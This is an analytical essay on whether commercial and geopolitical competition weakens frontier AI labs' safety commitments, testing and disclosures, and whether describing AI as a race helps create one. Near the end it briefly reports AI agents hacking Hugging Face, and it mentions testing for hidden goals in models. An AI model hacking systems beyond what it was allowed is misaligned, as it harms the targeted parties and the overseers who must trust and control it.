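In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

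The condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds. Suppose a rival's chatbot already gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. Anyone OpenAI turned away could go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that loosening its own safeguards would add little to the danger. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but the difference could be small.

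Fortune (2025) described criticism of this clause and of another change in the same revision, which made tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation optional instead of mandatory. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI took rivals into account, but it only allows weaker safeguards and doesn't itself weaken any. The change to disinformation testing did reduce what the company required of itself, but a company might drop a test for many reasons other than competition, including doubts about whether the test measures anything useful.

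### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, setting capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

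Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation in its own announcement, and only part of it concerns rivals:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
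- Governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic would have this security problem even without rivals, because a monopolist cannot reliably keep out the best intelligence agencies either. But a monopolist could wait until better security was available. Anthropic's case against waiting depends on competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

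Competition therefore led Anthropic to drop a promise about the future from its policy, but there is no sign that the company also removed a safeguard from an existing model at the time. Anthropic says it was able to implement the safeguards required so far. The new policy also makes some promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress.

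| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
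| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No firm promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The promise to match careful competitors is one a player in a stag hunt would make, but it will rarely apply if there are many competitors. If there were five, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. Under the policy, Anthropic promises least when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest according to the argument about racing.

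Some criticism of the change goes too far. Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, and since April its policy has stated that it may pause in other cases too. Yet in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that Anthropic will now consider such pauses only if its competitors do the same. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more accurate in writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", and gave it credit for admitting this openly.

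This is the best available evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company described the mechanism in its own policy. But a company that simply wants to go faster also has reason to blame its rivals, and Anthropic had relaxed the policy before without mentioning competition. In October 2024, it doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter set of safeguards, it decided that those safeguards need not protect its models from sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users rather than theft by staff. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier to follow.

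Anthropic now wants governments to impose a rule something like the promise it gave up. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is what one would expect from a company willing to accept a limit that also applies to its rivals.

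### The other companies' pledges

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cited conditions that depend on competitors. Nong told Krishan that OpenAI's conditions resemble Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely".

The retreat of four rivals from similar promises is weaker evidence about competition than Anthropic's written explanation, because other shared circumstances could also explain it. The companies all faced an American government that was unenthusiastic about regulation, and all their models were getting closer to the thresholds. A promise to stop at a threshold is easy to make when the threshold is distant, but harder to keep as it approaches, so even a company without rivals might have looked for a way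 out.

### Testing in days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety tests. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, whereas testers had only days to evaluate o3. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms it.

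This is the closest thing to a direct observation of competition shortening safety work, since there is a cause, an effect and witnesses. But the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models and its testers had to work out what to look for. By 2025 companies could automate many tests, and they released models more often, so each release was usually a smaller step. A fairer comparison would use two similar models, only one of which faced an imminent rival.

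More recent evidence is a little more reassuring. In the survey for the AI Safety Index, two companies reported that an outside tester had continuous access to a model for more than two weeks before release. OpenAI gave several groups early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates, and showed Britain's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards. METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. There are also too few qualified testers, so more time would not have solved that problem. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had commissioned no outside testing before release.

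Testing before release also misses the period when only a company's own staff and AI agents use a model. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of wide internal use before it begins instead of afterwards. A company in a hurry has a strong reason to start internal use early, because its newest model can help build the next one.

### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and risks, weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a report at first.

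Anyone can check these delays by comparing dates, but a late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor. A company may finish its tests and then take weeks to write up the results. Competition could encourage it to release the model before the report is ready, but so could impatience or a shortage of staff.

Frequent releases also make companies rely more on judgements about which models count as new and which changes are minor. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary model card. The changes may well have been harmless. The company regarded the earlier 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework.

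California's law on frontier AI now requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so late reports should become rarer. Reports published on time in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that competitive pressure has eased.

### Promised chips and people who left

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the allocation would not grow with OpenAI's total computing power. If that total tripled in a year, the allocation would be less than 7% of it, even if the team used it all at once.

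The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, left in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Unnamed people told reporters that OpenAI never gave the team the share it had promised. Outsiders cannot check this without records of who used the chips. Windows Central reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety, which he thought had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

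Leike's complaint is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, since he was in a position to know, but products can take priority over research at any company, even one without rivals. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI later in 2024, connected the problem to competition more directly. He wrote in January 2025 that even if one company wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up.

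People who resign are not a representative sample, because those who think the pace is reasonable tend to stay and rarely explain why in public. To show that racing drives safety researchers away, one would need to know whether they leave more often than other staff and whether more of them leave when competition intensifies.

### The latest grades

In the July 2026 index, the latest independent assessment of the companies, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

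| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
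| Mistral | – | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The last four columns are from summer 2026.

Of the eight companies with earlier grades, four received a lower grade, one a higher grade and three the same grade. The lower grades could reflect weaker safety practices, changes in the grading, or both. The new edition added indicators for military use and for companies' handling of serious incidents, and each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator.

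The experts' views also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but those controls do little to stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

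The companies with the best grades are also among those with the most capable models, which counts against the idea that a company has to neglect safety to stay ahead. This pattern agrees with *Racing to the precipice*, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions, but a simpler explanation is that rich companies can afford safety teams and older ones have had time to write policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that it was an interesting question whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest companies and had been in the field longest.

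### Staff, chips and money

Few usable figures exist for how much of their resources companies devote to safety. The most precise is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. Both statements could be true, because some safety work needs many people but little computing power. A figure for a single week can't show whether the share has risen or fallen.

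Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has since moved more than 100 technical employees from teams developing frontier models to other projects, including alignment. Anthropic gave up work those employees could have done to improve its next model. How much it gave up depends on the size of the teams they left and how long they stay away.

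The AI Safety Index survey asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai said its safety centre, which works on immediate product safety, had more than ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described or named their teams without giving numbers. A company that wanted to show that its safety staff was growing as fast as the rest of its staff could easily publish both headcounts.

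The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company, has promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026, it committed to investing at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not tell the institute how much of this would go to AI safety. The money might also pay for research that OpenAI would otherwise have had to fund itself, in which case it would add less new funding than it appears to.

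### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks it can also improve safety. His strategy for Anthropic is to adopt a responsible practice, succeed commercially, and so pressure rivals to copy it. In his November essay, he writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

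This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. Leike, for example, went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. But outsiders can't check how often the conversations change what rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. The pressure on rivals would then still be real, but it might push them towards the wrong practices.

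Safety frameworks are a better-documented example of copying. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced filters like Anthropic's, meant to block help with biological weapons. Its rivals might have written such policies without Anthropic's example.

Companies increasingly have safety frameworks because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to meet the basic requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute noticed that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic argues that voluntary policies helped shape these laws. If so, an example set in 2023 eventually became binding on companies that would never have followed it voluntarily, which may be the strongest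 argument for the race to the top.

Companies have also held products back. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it found thousands in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute cites it as a model its maker judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic gave up some sales by waiting until June 2026 to release a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. But a company can still use an unreleased model to write code and do research, so delaying a release slows the race less than delaying development does.

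Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. This shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. But the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic's refusal limited this work but did not end it.

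There is less evidence that customers reward safety. Amodei writes only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers. Anthropic has the best safety grade and has been very successful commercially, but its models are also among the most capable. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test whether customers choose the safer of two models with similar ability and price. Even then, customers might choose it because it makes fewer everyday mistakes, not because it protects against a catastrophe.

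Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

Gan estimates that a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by about 64%. By that rough estimate, if Anthropic's example made every company's models 20% less dangerous at each level of capability, but its presence also brought those levels forward by a little under three months, the lost research time would cancel the benefit. The estimate comes from one model with many assumptions, but it suggests that modest improvements in safety practices cannot make up for much acceleration.

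### Haste without rivals

Some of this behaviour might have happened without competition. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Companies compete for market share, but even a monopolist would want impressive products and rapid growth if it were about to sell shares. Breaking up or merging companies would do little to reduce haste that comes from trying to attract investors.

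Companies may also have honestly changed their minds. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chatbots, and it had to guess which tests would be informative years later. Some of its guesses were bad. A company that learns a test is useless should drop it, so critics who count every dropped requirement as erosion will overstate the problem. But the companies do most of the testing themselves, and they have a strong interest in finding that expensive requirements are unnecessary.

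Weak regulation is better understood as a condition that lets competition do harm than as a rival explanation for the harm. Airlines competed hard after 1978, but they could not lawfully skip required maintenance. If the law had required AI companies to keep their promises to pause, Anthropic would still have had a competitive reason to lobby against the rule, but it could not lawfully have dropped its promise.

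### What would separate the explanations

The most useful data would be a log for every major model showing when each safety test began and ended, which planned tests the company skipped, and when it planned to release the model. Researchers could then compare testing before and after rivals' unexpected launches.

Imagine a company that makes coding models and image generators. Before a rival launches a surprisingly good coding model, it tests its own coding models for 30 days on average and its image generators for 20. Afterwards the averages fall to 18 and 17. Testing time for coding models has fallen by 12 days, but three of those days may reflect something that affected both products, such as better automation. The remaining nine are the estimated effect of the rival's launch:

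$$(30 - 18) - (20 - 17) = 9.$$

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Main cause | Testing should shorten | Testing should not shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | After a rival's unexpected launch | When investors want results but no rival has moved |
| Haste for profit | Before share sales and big customers' deadlines | After a rival's launch that affects neither sales nor funding |
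| Honest change of view | For risks that new evidence makes less worrying | For other risks, whatever rivals do |
| Weak regulation | Where no law requires the test | Where regulators enforce a requirement |

A rival's launch can also give a company evidence about safety. If thousands of people use a similar model for a month without serious harm, the company has some reason to test its own model less. To separate this effect from competitive pressure, researchers could look at tests for dangers that depend on how a particular company trained its model, such as hidden goals. A rival's good experience is little evidence about those dangers, so if a company cut these tests too, competition would be the more likely reason.

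Researchers could also compare models just above the computing-power threshold in California's law with models just below it. If companies tested both groups similarly, the law would appear to make little difference. The comparison would fail if companies deliberately kept risky models just under the threshold.

The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could collect much of this information, and other companies could give evaluators the same access. Companies would probably object to publishing exact launch plans, but evaluators could release the figures a year later, when competitors would have little use for them.

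Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run until January could provide an early case, because the company announced the delay without knowing what its rivals would release in the meantime. If a rival takes a clear lead in December and Anthropic starts early, before finishing its planned security work, competition will be the most likely explanation. If Anthropic keeps to the delay despite such a lead, that will be some of the best evidence so far that a company can put safety before its position in the race.

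## Whether the transformative framing itself drives the race

A company or government deciding whether to hold back has to guess what the first to build transformative AI will gain. Some critics think this guess causes much of the harm. If influential people describe AI as one great transition that gives a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, anyone who believes them has good reason to hurry. People who warn about a race in these terms may then be helping to start it.

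Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the size of its effects, not by who brings them about first. The definition implies a race only if one also assumes that the technology will arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it will gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that these ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. China's top economic planning body has also called AI a "transformative technology", comparing it to the steam engine and electricity, but it presented AI as a way to develop the economy.

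Critics usually combine three claims: that AI development is not a race, that calling it a race makes it one, and that companies use the idea of a race to fight regulation. Each claim needs its own evidence. Lobbyists can exploit the idea just as easily whether or not it is true, and even if it is false today, it could be true in five years if enough governments act on it.

### A race without a finish line

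In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared in a book in 2026, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the best-known race story, in which America and China compete for global dominance, began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He points out, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon.

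This claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there is a race to AGI, but he thinks it is between companies, most of them American. The argument that competition erodes safety would still apply to those companies even if China had no interest in AGI.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and deny that the competition has a finish line. The space race had one, because everyone could see who reached the Moon first. In AI, they argue, neither the United States nor China can reach a point at which the other has to stop developing it. They think a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

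Arbel and Tokson also argue that racing ahead speeds up rivals. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods mostly secret. But other developers learned from the release that the approach worked, so they knew where to concentrate their efforts. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson think AI methods spread much more easily.

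This is a good argument against racing for prestige, but it is weaker against racing out of fear of domination. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns, so a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But a leader wouldn't need a permanent technical lead if it could use a few months' advantage to disable its rival. Arbel and Tokson call such an unprovoked attack a "moral abomination", but that wouldn't reassure a government that thinks its rival might carry one out.

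Companies can also feel pressure without a finish line, since the best model usually keeps its place for only a few months.

### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose two states, A and B, face the stag hunt described earlier, in which mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. A comes to believe there is a 10% chance that winning a race would bring lasting dominance, worth 20, when the real chance is zero. Racing alone then seems to A to be worth 2 more than it really is. Racing against B seems worth 1 more, because A would expect to win only half the time.

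The last column of the table adds a belief that any race, whether one state races or both do, carries a 10% risk of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 30.

| Outcome | A's real payoff | If A believes in the prize | If A believes in the prize and the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A races | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | −3 |

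If only A believes in the prize, A races whatever B does. Even if B knows that the prize is imaginary, it races too once it expects A to race, because it then gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would each get if both held back. A may then take B's racing as proof that the prize is real.

The race can start even if neither state believes in the prize. B will race if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that A believes in the prize and will therefore race. Public talk of winning can thus do harm even when everyone privately doubts the prize. To undo the harm, each state would have to learn that the other shares its doubts.

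Belief in the disaster turns the game back into a stag hunt, in which A holds back if it is more than 60% sure that B will. The effect of describing AI as transformative therefore depends partly on whether listeners hear about the prize, the danger or both. Even if both governments know that the technology is unsafe, they may still race if each is more afraid of the other getting it first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation a "suicide region".

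### Harm before any race begins

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. These risks include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked how AI researchers should respond, and looked for ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

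A government can lower its standards because of a competitor that isn't racing. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to integrate AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The quotation is unusually direct evidence that an official used the idea of a race to justify accepting a safety risk. His reasoning would be the same whether or not China was also cutting corners.

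Talk of an AI race can also weaken the case for safety in the rival country. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but the effect it describes is plausible.

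Several writers think talk of an AI race eventually produces a real one. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge introduced a collection of essays on the subject. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the essays' warning that the framing's accuracy matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson think this could happen through the security dilemma, in which every round of investment seems to confirm that the competition is real and urgent.

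There is little direct evidence that China has changed course because of what Americans say or do about AI. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, while the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. This is a small step in the direction the critics predict. But Chinese planners might have added the phrase because AI had become more capable, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to what Americans usually mean by AGI.

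### Did the talk come before the money?

Dated official statements and decisions provide a rough test of whether race talk leads or follows policy and investment. Those in the table come from Transformer, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, two publications of the think tank CNAS, *Killer Apps* (2019) and a 2021 article, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*

| Date | Statement or decision |
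|---|---|
| 2017 | China's State Council aims for world leadership in AI by 2030; Vladimir Putin says the leading nation will "become the ruler of the world" |
| 2018 | Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, says of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it" |
| 2019 | The White House launches the American AI Initiative, and the Pentagon publishes an AI strategy |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI urges a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI |
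| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| January 2025 | President Biden says in a farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan declares "a race to achieve global dominance" |
| September 2026 | President Trump tells the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" |

Talk of an arms race in AI largely came before the increase in military spending. Griffin was asking for more investment in AI while denying that an arms race had begun. The Pentagon's budget request for AI slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of the commission's fivefold increase.

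The chip controls also followed years of warnings, and some of the people behind them took AGI seriously. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces much of the work to a few officials with links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, which had introduced the term "transformative AI", helped to fund the centre. This is the clearest path from worry about transformative AI to a policy meant to keep one country ahead. It does not show that the funder chose the policy, and officials also had ordinary military reasons to limit China's access to chips. (Open Philanthropy, under its new name, is also Transformer's main funder.)

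Commercial development mostly came before official talk of a race to AGI. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, but the congressional commission didn't propose a Manhattan Project for AGI until 2024. Company leaders had tried to interest the government much earlier. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch.

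The order of events can't prove whether the talk caused the spending, because China's 2017 plan and the rapid progress of AI may have produced both.

Governments have also used similar language to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to chips to slow it down, and required companies to report basic safety information. Trump cancelled that requirement and later relaxed the chip restrictions. Both presidents wanted America to lead, so the idea of a race seems to have given them a reason to act without determining which policies they chose. Their beliefs about AGI may have mattered more. If the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, it makes sense to withhold chips from a rival, but if winning means that the world buys American technology, it makes sense to sell them.

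### China as an argument against rules

Of the three claims, the claim that the race is used to resist regulation has the best evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group, dates the practice to the mid-2010s. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website.

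The argument can support many other requests too. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Sacks told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

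People who profit from an argument can still be right. Some rules would slow American developers, and that might matter if Chinese developers were close behind and less careful. But almost every safety rule takes some time to follow, so rejecting every rule that causes delay would mean rejecting nearly all of them. Arbel and Tokson see no reason to exempt AI from regulation, since governments already weigh the benefits of leadership against the harms of unregulated markets in medicines, cars and toxic chemicals.

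The argument doesn't always succeed. SB 1047 failed, but California passed a frontier AI law a year later. Companies also use the rivalry to argue for restrictions. Anthropic has cited it in support of tighter export controls, which Nvidia opposes because it wants to sell chips abroad.

The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) relays the view that the United States does not regulate the race among its own companies largely because of its rivalry with China. On that view, Washington cannot control the companies until it reaches an agreement with Beijing. Talk of a race would then make competition between states a reason to tolerate competition between companies, as well as giving lobbyists an excuse.

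### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a different description of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They group AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and transformative. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their view is therefore compatible with transformative AI at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, where electricity belongs, but not with a sudden leap to a machine that determines who rules the world.

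If AI is like electricity, getting it a few months early is worth much less. No country won a race for electricity, because factories gained from it as they installed motors and reorganised their work, and latecomers could do the same. A government that saw AI this way would care more about how well its hospitals and businesses used AI than about who had the best model in a given month.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added in September that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that people who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. Later that year, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) took the more conditional position that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI emerges, if it ever does.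 They expected existing benchmarks to be largely solved by 2028, but AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

These statements predate the results of 2026. The forecast about benchmarks now looks too cautious, since AI has largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. The warning that high scores do not amount to automation has held up better. People still use AI for only a small part of the work it could affect, and at Google DeepMind a human still has to help with most code changes. The description of AI as "tool-like" is harder to defend after a Claude model found the core of a major algorithm with no human input and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026, for publication in 2027.

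*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is not normal, it is especially important for the United States and the West to keep control of it and not to slow their defensive work while adversaries speed up attacks. This supports the critics' charge that the transformative framing drives the race, since the essay uses the belief that AI is exceptional as a reason not to slow down.

### Competing under another name

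However, accepting that AI is a normal technology would not necessarily end the race. Companies compete for customers and states for power whatever they call the technology. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that the narrative comes largely from treating AI as a matter of national security, which requires no belief in AGI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that the race has a finish line or that anyone can gain a permanent advantage, but considers the competition real.

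Officials can evidently race without expecting a sudden transition. In remarks that Transformer quotes, the Trump White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful and already more or less disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, still talked about winning, which he defined as the world running on American technology.

The framing can change how much risk seems worth taking. Few people would accept a chance of catastrophe to sell more software, but some might accept it to avoid permanent rule by an enemy. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary competition to continue without the race framing, but they think developers would then take more time over testing and safeguards, if only to avoid liability.

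### When the warning may be true

Critics of the framing also have to consider that AI might be as transformative as the framing claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" that predicts AI will soon automate its own development, surpass the most capable humans at nearly every cognitive task, and transform the world very quickly. Williams thinks it is wrong to dismiss this view as the work of charlatans, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously.

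If they are right, keeping quiet would not remove the prize. Developers can see what their own systems do, so they would keep competing while the public heard less about the danger. But talk of a prize could start a race over nothing if they are wrong, as in the example of A and B. Nobody can yet be sure which is true, so both speaking and staying silent carry risks.

The same framing has also led people to call for restraint. Sinha, who considers the language of superintelligence misleading, counts at least one wave of public alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The September 2026 wave followed the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees of AI companies had already signed the July statement on pacing, and the Dutch government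 released the joint statement that September.

Amodei used the framing in 2024 to argue that democracies should build the most powerful AI first, and in 2026 to ask them to slow down. He was still convinced that AI would be transformative, but he had become more worried that it would soon be dangerous. His change resembles the last column of the table, where fear of a disaster makes A willing to hold back if B will.

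A speaker can therefore describe the scale and danger of transformative AI without promising victory to whoever builds it first. But governments deciding whether to trust American restraint also listen to other Americans. Ten days after Amodei published his essay, Trump told the United Nations that the winner of the race for superintelligence would win everything that mattered.
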